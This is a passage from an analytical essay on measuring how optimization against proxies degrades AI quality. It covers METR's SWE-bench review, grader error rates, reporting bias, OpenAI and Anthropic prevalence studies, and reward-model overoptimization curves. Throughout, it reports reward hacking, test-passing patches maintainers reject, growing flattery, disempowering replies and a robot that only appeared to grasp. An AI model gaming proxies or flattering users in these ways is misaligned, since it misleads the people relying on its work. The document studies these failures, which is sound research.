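METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) bears more directly on the claim about unmeasured qualities. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a patch (a change to the code), and automated tests, the proxy here, decide whether it solves the problem. The tests don't check whether the code is readable or follows the project's conventions, and they can miss damage to other features, though all of this matters to the project's maintainers.

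METR paid four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by five AI models, on 95 of the problems. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. The best models of the time passed the tests far more often than they satisfied the maintainers. On average, the share of patches that maintainers would accept was 34.9 percentage points below the share that passed the tests.

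But METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had actually adopted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. A patch can therefore be good enough for the project and still have about a one-in-three chance of rejection, because reviewers differ in taste or have raised their standards since.

METR adjusted for this by treating 68% as the full score. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. The adjustment reduces the average gap from 34.9 to 24.2 points. Working backwards from these two gaps gives approximate averages for the five models:

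| Out of 100 AI attempts | Number |
|---|---|
| Pass the automated tests | 58 |
| Maintainers would accept | 23 |
| Accepted, after adjustment for the human baseline | 33 |

Almost a third of the unadjusted gap came from the strictness of the reviewers, and without the human patches a reader would have blamed the AI models for all of it. The 68% baseline rests on just 47 patches, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 54% to 80%. The adjusted gap of 24.2 points would be about 16 points at the lower end of that interval and 29 at the upper. METR leaves this uncertainty out of its own intervals.

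METR used the human patches as a baseline for the reviewers, but it didn't compare the agents with versions trained less on passing tests. The gap therefore shows how much the tests leave out, but it can't show how much quality the training destroyed. The agents may never have written code to the maintainers' standards. They also had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults, and notes that newer models might do better than the ones it tested, the latest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

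### What incident databases can't count

METR started with a list of problems and checked the outcome of each. Incident databases start with reports of harm, and nobody files a report when a system works. A database can show that a kind of failure exists, help researchers decide what to look for, and set a minimum for the failure rate. If a product has 500 business customers and the database contains verified failures at ten of them, at least 2% of customers have had a failure.

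It can't set a maximum, because unreported failures leave no trace in it, and it can't show a trend unless somebody also counts the systems in use. Suppose that every failure reaches the database (a generous assumption) and the numbers are these:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 40 | 60 |
| Deployed systems | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Incidents per 100 systems | 4 | 2 |

Incidents rose by half while the failure rate fell by half, so the first row alone would suggest the wrong trend. If the number of deployed systems had stayed at 1,000, the same incident counts would have meant a rise from 4 to 6 failures per 100 systems. The collection of about 60 examples of specification gaming on DeepMind's website has the same limitation, because it lists failures without the number of trials.

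### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Even with a complete count of trials, the failure rate depends on which ones are graded as failures, and for thousands of replies the grader is usually a language model. Two numbers measure the grader's reliability. Sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and specificity is the share of sound replies it does not flag.

Say that a grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% looks for missing candour in an assistant's replies and flags 6% of them. If the true rate is p, the flagged share consists of the real failures it catches and the sound replies it wrongly flags:

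0.06 = 0.80p + 0.05(1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (0.06 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) ≈ 0.013,

or about 1.3%. Out of 1,000 replies, roughly 13 really lack candour, and the grader catches 11 of them. It also flags 49 of the 987 sound replies. More than four in five of its flags are false, although it is right about 95% of the sound replies, because there are so many more of those.

These error rates are realistic. According to Gabor and colleagues, METR's automated judge for reward hacking wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs and missed 16.7% of the hacks. If 2.3% of runs are hacks, as METR found for GPT-5, a judge with those error rates would flag about 6.4% of all runs, nearly three times the true rate. Researchers who report the flags without checking them by hand would exaggerate the problem.

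When failures are common, a grader can undercount them instead. If the grader in the example flagged 57% of replies, the true rate would be about 69%, because the failures it missed would outnumber its false alarms.

The correction is only as good as the two error rates, and researchers seldom know them well. Gabor and colleagues measured how often GPT-5 missed a hack using just 12 hacks, of which it missed two. They also didn't manually check most of the solutions that no judge or test had flagged, so hacks that escaped every detector would make the true miss rate higher. For rare failures, a small error in the specificity matters even more, as the middle column of this table shows (sensitivity stays at 80%):

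| Specificity | True rate if the grader flags 6% | True difference if it flags 9% of tuned and 6% of untuned replies |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0% | 4.1 points |
| 95% | 1.3% | 4.0 points |
| 96% | 2.6% | 3.9 points |
| 98% | 5.1% | 3.8 points |

An uncertainty of a few percentage points in the specificity is enough to change the estimated failure rate from zero to one reply in twenty. Chance adds more uncertainty, because even with 1,000 replies and both error rates known exactly, the 95% interval around the 1.3% estimate includes zero.

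The last column varies much less. When the same grader scores the tuned assistant and an untuned control, its false alarms affect both and largely cancel out, so the difference barely depends on the specificity. The true difference is the observed one divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), here 3/0.75 = 4 points. A control therefore helps with an unreliable grader as well as with a changing baseline. This works only if the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on both versions. If tuning has made the replies longer or warmer, the grader may misjudge them more often, so somebody should check a random sample from each version by hand.

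## How severe degradation is once mild cases are counted

A failure rate counts every failure equally, so it can't show how severe failures typically are. Public reports are also a poor guide to typical severity, because the severity of a case affects whether anyone reports it.

### When worse cases are easier to notice

Suppose 100 AI systems have each lost some candour. The loss has a severity of 1 in 90 of them and 10 in the other 10, where a severity of 10 means ten times as much harm. The average severity is 1.9. If each unit of severity adds 5 percentage points to the chance that somebody notices and reports the loss, a mild case has a 5% chance of becoming public and a severe one has a 50% chance. On average, the public then hears of 4.5 mild cases and 5 severe ones. Severe cases make up 53% of the reports, though they are 10% of all cases, and the average reported severity is about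 5.7, three times the true average.

Statisticians call this size-biased sampling. Write f(s) for the share of cases that have severity s, E[S] for the average severity, and ks for the chance that a case of severity s becomes public. The share of reports that have severity s is then

s × f(s) / E[S],

and the average severity of the reports is

E[S²] / E[S].

In the example, E[S²] is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9, and 10.9/1.9 is about 5.7. The constant k cancels, so the distortion is the same whether people report half of the severe cases or one in a thousand, and collecting more reports doesn't reduce it.

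*Size bias for one and all* (Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman, 2013) introduces size bias with the example of a bus stop. If the gaps between buses alternate between 5 and 15 minutes, the average gap is 10 minutes. But a passenger who arrives at a random moment is three times as likely to be in a long gap as in a short one, so the average gap that passengers experience is 12.5 minutes.

The formula can also be written as E[S] + Var(S)/E[S], where Var(S), the variance, measures how much severity differs from case to case. Under this rule, the average severity in the reports can't be lower than the average across all cases, and it overshoots by more when cases differ more. If every loss were equally bad, the two averages would be equal.

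Systems with no loss never appear in the reports. Adding 900 unharmed systems to the example would lower the average loss per system from 1.9 to 0.19, but the public would still hear of the same 4.5 mild and 5 severe cases. Even a perfect estimate of the severity of known losses would therefore not measure the average effect of optimization on a system.

A researcher who knew the reporting rule could correct the bias by weighting each report by one divided by its severity. The 5 severe reports would then count as 0.5 and the 4.5 mild ones would still count as 4.5, which restores the true ratio of nine mild cases to one severe case. For AI failures, nobody knows the rule, and severe cases may not be more likely to be reported than mild ones.

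### When the worst harm is hard to see

People report the problems they notice, which aren't always the most harmful. ChatGPT's goblins were easy to spot and hurt nobody. A large harm can escape notice if it is spread across enough people. For instance, one assistant might steer 50 million people towards slightly worse purchases that cost them $2 each, while another gives 100 people financial advice that costs them $10,000 each. The bad purchases add up to $100 million, but hardly anyone would complain about losing $2 or trace it to the assistant. The bad advice costs $1 million in total and would probably make the news.

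To allow for this, let V be the visibility of a case, and let the chance of a report be proportional to V instead of S. The average reported severity becomes

E[SV] / E[V].

The average reported severity is lower than the true average whenever worse cases tend to be harder to see. For example, if the 90 mild losses in the same 100 systems are funny verbal habits with a 50% chance of becoming public, and the 10 severe ones are diffuse harms with a 5% chance, the public will hear of, on average, 45 mild cases and 0.5 severe ones. The average reported severity is then 1.1, although the true average is still 1.9.

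| Chance that a case becomes public | Average reported severity | Severe cases as a share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every case | 1.9 | 10% |
| Proportional to severity | 5.7 | 53% |
| Proportional to the square of severity | 9.3 | 92% |
| Ten times higher for mild cases | 1.1 | 1% |

All four rows describe the same 100 systems. Someone who has only the reports can't tell which row applies, and different rows may apply to different kinds of harm. When an assistant harms one person suddenly, a worse outcome probably attracts more attention. A slow loss of candour across millions of conversations is more like the last row. The record could then exaggerate how bad sudden, personal harms usually are and leave out most of the diffuse ones.

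### Why published losses are too large on average

Size bias favours cases that really are severe. Selective publication can also make a loss look larger than it is.

Suppose tuning on thumbs-up ratings has lowered an assistant's candour from 70% to 67%, and many teams test for this, each using 480 flawed business plans per version. Their estimates will scatter around the true loss of 3 points, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) of about 3 points. By convention, a result is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or 5.9 points here, so a team that measured the loss exactly right would not get a significant result. About 17% of the teams will get one, and their estimates will average 7.5 points. If only these teams publish, readers will think the loss is two and a half times its true size.

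Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this factor the exaggeration ratio. It is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect size, and it shrinks as sample size increases. With about 3,800 plans per version, 80% of the teams would get a significant result, and the ratio would be only 1.12.

In small studies of small effects, the ratio can be very large. One of Gelman and Carlin's examples is a study that found a 17-point difference in voting preferences between American women at different stages of the menstrual cycle. Support for Barack Obama moved only 7 points in the polls during the whole 2012 campaign, so they considered 2 points a generous guess at the true difference. The study's standard error was 8.1 points. If the true difference is 2 points, statistically significant estimates from such a study will on average be 9.7 times the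 size of the true difference, and 24% of them will point in the wrong direction.

The calculation requires a plausible effect size from outside the study, and there is little evidence from which to estimate one for a quality such as candour. Gelman and Carlin suggest trying a range of values. Gelman (2016) later said he wouldn't typically use these tools, because he prefers not to summarize results by their statistical significance. If every team in the candour example published its estimate, significant or not, the average would be close to 3 points and would need no correction. Exaggeration is also negligible in very large studies, such as Meta's experiment with hearts, and when it occurs, it affects reported improvements as much as reported losses.

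### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT

Companies can avoid the bias in public reports by measuring all conversations, or a random sample of them, instead of waiting for complaints. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the 0.07% figure for psychosis or mania and estimates for two other rare patterns. The last column assumes 800 million weekly users, roughly the figure Sam Altman gave the month the paper was published.

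| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Adding up the rows would count some people twice, because a user can show more than one of these signs. For suicide, the percentage of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, whereas the percentage of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

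OpenAI's post doesn't give the sample size or the detection system's error rates. OpenAI says the system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases, and warns that the estimates may "change materially" as the methods improve. For patterns this rare, false alarms could make up a large part of the total. The system can also miss cases. In a later post about self-harm and harm to others, OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be subtle, spread over several messages or buried in ordinary conversation. OpenAI found that when ChatGPT failed to block content it should have, a classifier had usually underestimated how severe the content was.

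A more basic limitation is that the percentages describe users, not the quality of ChatGPT's replies. A person in a manic episode counts towards the 0.07% even if ChatGPT responds perfectly. OpenAI also tested the replies, using more than 1,000 challenging mental-health conversations. The August version of GPT-5 followed OpenAI's guidelines in 27% of them, and the October version in 92%. OpenAI deliberately picked conversations in which a model was likely to fail, and it says the resulting error rates don't represent ordinary use. For ordinary use, it estimates that the update reduced undesired replies in challenging mental-health conversations by 65%, but it doesn't say how common they had been.

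### A week of Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of its assistant Claude, grades the severity of each case, so mild cases can be compared with severe ones. The researchers drew a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will give users false beliefs, replace their value judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values.

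A small model first screened out conversations in which this risk hardly arises, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the remaining 110,233 from "none" to "severe" for each of the three risks. In the case of false beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, validating a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe. Anthropic published these approximate rates in a summary of the study:

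| Risk | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements that aren't the user's own | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions against the user's values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

For false beliefs, there are about 22 mild cases for every severe one, and severe cases make up less than 4% of the total. We can use these proportions to illustrate how size bias could affect real data. The study's grades have no numeric values, but if a mild case counts as 1, a moderate one as 3 and a severe one as 10, the average severity is 1.7. If people reported cases in proportion to these weights, severe cases would make up 21% of the reports, and the average reported severity would be about 3.6.

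Opus's grades are approximate. When people graded 50 of the conversations, Opus gave the same grade in 74% of comparisons and came within one level in 96%. One-level errors matter most for the severe grade because it is the rarest. If Opus had wrongly raised some conversations from moderate to severe, and their number equaled 5% of those it graded moderate, they would make up about a quarter of the severe cases of false belief. The screening probably distorts the ratio of mild to severe cases too. In a separate test, it dropped about 12% of the conversations with a moderate or severe risk and a larger share of the mild ones, so mild cases may outnumber severe ones by even more than the table suggests. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating the results as precise estimates.

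The averages also combine subjects with very different rates. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Since software came up in about 40% of conversations, a product with fewer programmers among its users could have a much higher overall rate with the same model.

The findings above concern the risk of harm. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. They found signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted or out-of-character actions in 0.018%. They consider these figures a likely lower bound, because they could see regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. That is reasonable if false alarms are rare, but they had only a handful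 of confirmed examples to check this against.

### Harm that users rate highly

The Claude study also provides some evidence that users can be harmed without noticing. Sharma and colleagues applied the same grading to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This was true even where users seemed to have adopted a false belief because of Claude, but the share was well below average where users had acted against their own values.

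The low ratings for regretted actions result partly from the method, because expressions of regret were among the signs the classifier looked for. But the high ratings for false beliefs fit the last row of the table of reporting rules. A person who has come to believe in a conspiracy doesn't think anything has gone wrong, so has no reason to complain. In the random sample, signs of adopted false beliefs were more than twice as common as signs of regretted actions, yet a developer who relied on complaints would hear mostly about the regretted actions.

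The people who rate conversations aren't typical users, and Anthropic thinks they tend to rate especially good and especially bad conversations. The result therefore shows that users can approve of a harmful conversation, but not how often they do.

### How much of this did optimization cause?

Both companies measured how often a pattern related to harm occurs. Neither compared its assistant with a less optimized version, so these rates don't measure degradation.

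The high ratings give reason to suspect that training on thumbs-up would encourage such conversations. Sharma and colleagues tested a related idea by writing 360 artificial conversations designed to invite a disempowering reply and having Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce up to 32 replies to each. They then selected the reply scored highest by a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing from more replies optimizes this score, the proxy here, more strongly. The share of disempowering replies did not change substantially as the number of replies increased.

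This part of the study comes closest to measuring degradation, and it found little. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already been through Anthropic's training, and the test can't show what that training had done to it. The model that graded the replies also sometimes judged similar replies differently for no apparent reason.

Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues decline to attribute this rise to any particular model. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Like any before-and-after comparison without a control, this one can't rule out such explanations.

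### Small rates and very large numbers of users

Sharma and colleagues estimate that if Claude's rate (0.076%) applied to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would carry a severe risk of false beliefs. Here "severe" describes the risk in a single conversation, while the count of 76,000 reflects how widely people use the product. A headline that calls the problem severe could refer to the risk in each conversation or to the number of conversations affected, so it helps to give the rate and the count together.

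With enough users, almost any failure affects many people. A problem that affects one user in a million would still affect 800 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. The most widely used products will also have more of the rare, extreme cases that damage a product's reputation, even if a user is no safer with a smaller competitor.

Mild cases also matter more when there are many users. At 100 million conversations a day, about 1.7 million would carry a mild risk of false beliefs. Mild cases outnumber severe ones by about 22 to one, so they do more total harm if each does more than 1/22 as much harm as a severe case, but nobody has measured how the harm of a mild case compares with that of a severe one.

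Some people would refuse to add mild and severe cases together because they think that leaving wrong statistics uncorrected, however many times, is never as bad as confirming one user's delusion. They would judge the assistant by its severe cases alone, while someone who accepts the sum also needs to know about the mild ones.

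## Whether quality keeps falling as optimization gets stronger

A count of quality losses describes systems only at the optimization strength where their developers stopped. A developer deciding whether to train for longer also needs to know what more training will do. In the best measurements, quality rises before any fall, instead of declining steadily as optimization of the proxy continues. Several common ways of collecting evidence can produce an apparent decline when there is none.

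### Four shapes and two measurements

Suppose a company tunes its assistant at five strengths and measures its candour, as a percentage, at each. With invented numbers, the results could look like any of these:

| Shape | None | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 70 | 68 | 65 | 62 | 60 |
| Rise then fall | 70 | 78 | 80 | 72 | 60 |
| Fall then recovery | 70 | 58 | 50 | 54 | 60 |
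| No trend | 70 | 61 | 66 | 69 | 60 |

A team that tests only the untuned assistant and the most strongly tuned one will report a ten-point loss in every row. In the "no trend" row, that loss is chance variation in the readings, because candour has stayed at about 65. The best choice of tuning strength also depends on the row, since medium tuning is best if candour rises and then falls but worst if it falls and then recovers.

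Two measurements can also miss a large change completely. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n replies to a prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n pushes harder on the proxy. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, work through a toy example. Let x be the share of replies that a given reply outscores on the proxy, and let its true quality be proportional to x¹²(1 − x). Quality then rises with the proxy score for the lower 92% of replies and drops to zero at the very top. The average quality of the reply that best-of-n returns is proportional to

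n / ((n + 12)(n + 13)).

On a scale where the best possible reply has a quality of 1, average quality is 0.19 at n = 1, 0.68 at n = 12, and 0.19 again at n = 156. Selecting from 12 replies mostly weeds out the bad ones, but with 156, the selected reply nearly always comes from the very top of the proxy's ranking, where quality is poor. Anyone who compared only n = 1 with n = 156 would conclude that selection had no effect on quality.

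### A measured curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured such curves with language models, and later studies still follow its design. A reward model predicts which of two replies people would prefer. Asking people to rate replies at every optimization strength would have cost too much, so the team used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. They then optimized replies against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which the optimization never used.

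They measured strength as a distance d from the starting model. This is the square root of the KL divergence, which expresses how far the probabilities of different replies have shifted. For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

It is about 6 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000. Write R(d) for the gold score, counted from the starting model's. The curves that fitted best were

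best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where α reflects how fast the score improves at first and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down. Both curves rise and then fall. Gao's team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is much stronger evidence than a good fit to data the team had already seen.

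A gold score that has started to fall can still be higher than it was before optimization. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at n = 100, the formula implies that best-of-n would need about five million replies per prompt to lose the whole gain, though that is far beyond the tested range. With reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

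The gold score is also an overall score, so it can rise while candour falls.

### An imperfect proxy needn't cause a fall

Gao and colleagues explain why random errors in the proxy can't account for the downturn. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average,

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

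points of true quality. If the two variances are equal, that is half a point. The developer gets less than the proxy promised, but quality never falls. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an even simpler case. A proxy that overrates every reply by the same amount still ranks them all correctly, so picking the highest scorer can't make the replies worse on average.

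Quality falls only if the proxy's errors grow at the extremes. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Gao's team thinks errors of this kind are the main reason the gold score began to fall.

Quality can also stay the same while the proxy rises. Wahi describes an AI system whose prompt was revised to raise the scores a second model gave its explanations. After one revision copied the vocabulary that the second model scored higher, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change. Wahi cautions that this comparison of only two versions doesn't estimate a full curve.

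### What later work confirmed and qualified

Other researchers have also found that quality rises and then falls. Karwowski and colleagues saw this in 19.3% of their grid results. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), one of several studies that reuse the gold-model design, reports that combining several reward models reduces overoptimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) note in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the same pattern appears with methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

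Aouad's team measured how much a larger set of preferences helps. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy could reach grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were proportional to that quantity, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth, because a plain logarithm fits the smallest proxy almost equally well.

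Khalaf and colleagues found more variety when they trained 32 small proxies, using four amounts of data, with and without random label errors, and four runs of each combination. In some cases the true reward (again the score of a gold model) rose and then fell. In others it fell from the start, or it fell or stayed flat until n was large and then rose sharply. Their main theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", claims more than the theorem proves. Under certain conditions, the theorem guarantees that the curve has at most one turning point, which is also true of a curve that only rises. Even with this guarantee, three successively lower readings could miss an early peak or a later recovery.

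How quality changes as optimization gets stronger depends on the optimization method as well as the proxy. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) presents a version of best-of-n that stays close to what the starting model would normally write. Its performance never gets worse as n grows, whereas ordinary best-of-n remains vulnerable to reward hacking.

In all the gold-model studies, the gold model is itself a proxy. If it rewards flattery as much as the smaller model does, an assistant can become steadily more flattering while both scores go up. Human labels wouldn't fully solve this. Gao's team mentions a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. Aouad's team leaves tests with real human preferences to future work. Researchers can avoid this problem when answers are simply right or wrong. *From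 Curiosity to Caution* (2026), for example, studies reward hacking by measuring accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at different values of n, but there is no such answer key for candour.

Direct measurements of a particular quality are scarcer. Sharma and colleagues found no substantial change in Claude's disempowering replies, but they chose from at most 32 candidates. That corresponds to a KL divergence of about 2.5, a quarter of the range Gao's team covered, so quality could still fall under stronger optimization.

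### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The Inverse Scaling Prize shows what can go wrong when people deliberately collect falling curves. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest, which offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. In one winning task, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a misspelling such as "prios". Small models usually copy the mistake, but larger ones more often correct it, probably because they have learned more strongly what a normal sentence looks like.

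Entrants had to submit plots of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed, so they could discard any task that didn't show inverse scaling before entering. The organizers received 99 submissions in two rounds and gave third prizes to 11. They gave no second or grand prize, partly because many tasks didn't sufficiently show that failure would matter in the real world. Nobody knows how many tasks the entrants tried and dropped, so these figures can't show how common inverse scaling is. To guard against flukes, the organizers tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, and most of the winning trends held up across most model families.

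They held up less well at larger scale. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had received about four and a half times as much training compute as any model in the contest. The results were:

| Trend with PaLM | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Still falling | 4 |
| Falling, then rising | 6 |
| Rising throughout | 1 |

A U-shaped curve looks like a steady fall if the measurements stop at its lowest point, so a contest that rewards falling curves will collect many U-shaped curves that were cut off there. Wei and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that medium-sized models are just capable enough to be misled by an easier task hidden in the question, while larger models can ignore it.

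In several of the U-shaped tasks, the largest PaLM model still did no better than the smallest, so the upturns don't mean that the problems went away. Each curve is also based on only four model sizes. Trends can reverse for the worse too. McKenzie and colleagues found that performance on a task about resisting instructions planted in a text first improved with scale and then declined. These models are old, but extending a trend beyond the measured range is risky regardless of the models' age.

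Model size is also different from optimization strength. A larger model predicts text better, which is the proxy here, but it can also do things that a smaller model can't, however strongly the smaller one is optimized. The contest's measure of scale was training compute, which combines model size with the amount of data. A closer test would follow one model through training, so that its size stays fixed. The organizers ran such tests on some Anthropic models, but the counts of winning and U-shaped tasks come from comparing finished models of different sizes.

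### Why the end of the curve is often missing

Developers watch some qualities during training, and when one drops, they stop or return to an earlier version. The record of a watched quality therefore usually ends soon after the first visible fall, whether or not the quality would have recovered. For example, OpenAI withdrew its most flattering GPT-4o update within days, so nobody knows whether further training in the same direction would have made the flattery worse.

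Stopping can also bend the average curve. Suppose 100 training runs start with candour at 70, and each increase in strength costs half of them 10 points and leaves the other half unharmed:

| Average candour | None | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| If every run continues | 70 | 65 | 60 |
| If developers stop the harmed runs at low strength | 70 | 65 | 70 |

In the bottom row, a steady fall looks like a fall with a full recovery, because only unharmed runs reach high strength.

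Precautions built into training can also hide the later part of the curve. Developers often add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping early, because the gold score still depended only on how far the model had moved, and the model didn't move as far. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. A product trained with such a penalty may never reach the falling part of the curve. Developers have no reason to stop training to protect a quality that nobody monitors, but nobody records the curve for that quality either.

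### A false decline from choosing the best checkpoint

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and may later compare the best one with the last. Suppose 10 checkpoints are equally good and each measurement has a standard error of 1 point. The highest of the 10 readings will be about 1.5 points too high on average, because choosing the highest reading favors upward measurement errors. The last reading will be right on average, so the last checkpoint will appear about 1.5 points worse than the best even though quality hasn't declined. In nine runs out of ten, the highest reading will come before the last one, so quality will seem to have peaked and then fallen.

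More checkpoints make the error larger:

| Equally good checkpoints | Average false decline, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The table assumes independent, normally distributed errors. If candour is around 70%, getting the standard error down to 1 point takes about 2,100 business plans per checkpoint. With 100 plans, the standard error is 4.6 points and the false decline across 10 checkpoints is about 7 points.

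Testing every checkpoint on the same plans reduces the false decline, because an unusually hard set lowers all the readings together. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the false decline is half as large as it would be with uncorrelated errors. A team can remove the bias by choosing the best checkpoint on one set of plans and then comparing it with the last checkpoint on a new set.

The same caution applies to measured peaks. Aouad and colleagues picked the best n for each proxy after seeing the results, using the same 128 prompts to find the peak and to measure its height. This makes the measured peaks too high, though probably not by much, because estimates for neighbouring values of n share most of their replies. Fitting a curve to all the readings, as Gao's team did, relies less on any one of them. But their best-of-n formula must eventually fall whenever β is positive, so a fall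 in the fitted curve beyond the range of the data isn't evidence that quality falls there.

### Why product releases don't form a curve

A company's successive releases are a poor measure of increasing optimization strength, because a new release may also have a different base model, training data, reward and system prompt. Any of these could hide a loss caused by stronger tuning, or cause a loss unrelated to tuning. The rise in goblin mentions across ChatGPT versions has this problem, since the later versions differed in much more than how strongly OpenAI had optimized for one reward.

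Releases also lack a common scale for how strongly they were optimized. Even in Gao's controlled experiments, reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for the same improvement, and the team advises against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. A company that changes its training method between releases can't easily tell which release it optimized harder. The company also releases only the candidates that pass its tests, so the public never sees the candidates that failed.

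### What would show a steady decline

To show that a quality only falls as optimization gets stronger, a team would have to choose several strengths in advance, including zero, and measure the quality at all of them regardless of the early results. The number of strengths matters because chance can produce a falling sequence. If tuning has no effect and the errors are independent and equally large, k readings have a 1/k! chance of falling at every step, which is 50% for two readings, 17% for three and less than 1% for five. A team that tracks 20 unaffected qualities at three strengths should expect about three of them to fall at every step.

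The team would also need to repeat the training at each strength, because a second run with the same settings may turn out differently. More test questions can't substitute for more runs, since they only make the measurement of one model more precise. The team also couldn't use the quality to decide when to stop or which checkpoint to keep. Even then, the result would apply only to the strengths tested, as the upturns with PaLM show.

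Meta's randomized experiment with predicted hearts partly meets this standard because it tested three weights, including zero. But it had only one trained version at each weight, and it can't show what would have happened above 0.3.

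## What measurement planned in advance requires

The three views of the record disagree about numbers missing from it, such as how many systems were optimized without their unmeasured qualities getting worse. A fourth view is that more cases can't settle the dispute and only prospective measurement can. In prospective measurement, researchers choose the qualities to measure, the comparison and the schedule before the optimization starts, so the decision to measure something can't depend on how striking the result is.

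### A design for the thumbs-up assistant

Suppose a company is about to tune its assistant on thumbs-up ratings and wants to know what the tuning will do to everything else. A prospective study would have seven parts:

1. List the qualities to measure, such as candour and accuracy, and write a scoring rule for each. Because no list is complete, also set aside some replies for an open-ended search, in which people and software look for anything that differs between versions.
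2. Train a control from the same starting model without the thumbs-up signal. A second control, trained on random thumbs, would separate the effect of users' ratings from the effect of extra training.
3. Draw a random sample of real conversations, instead of picking prompts that tend to cause trouble, and state which users and products the sample leaves out.
4. Choose the tuning strengths in advance and measure all of them, whatever the first results look like.
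5. Shuffle the replies so that graders, whether people or models, don't know which version wrote them.
6. Set dates for follow-up, for example one month, six months and a year after launch.
7. Register the plan publicly, and publish every result, including the qualities that didn't change.

The open-ended search favours whatever chance has exaggerated, so the team should treat each finding as unconfirmed until it appears again in fresh replies. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) illustrates the size of this effect with online experiments at a company that wanted to know which short-term metrics to trust. The apparent benefit of one selection method was 0.562 when the same customers supplied both the decision and its score, but 0.249 when different customers supplied the score.

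### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried several of these parts together. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a way to estimate how a new model will behave before the public uses it:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
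2. Have the new model write the next reply.
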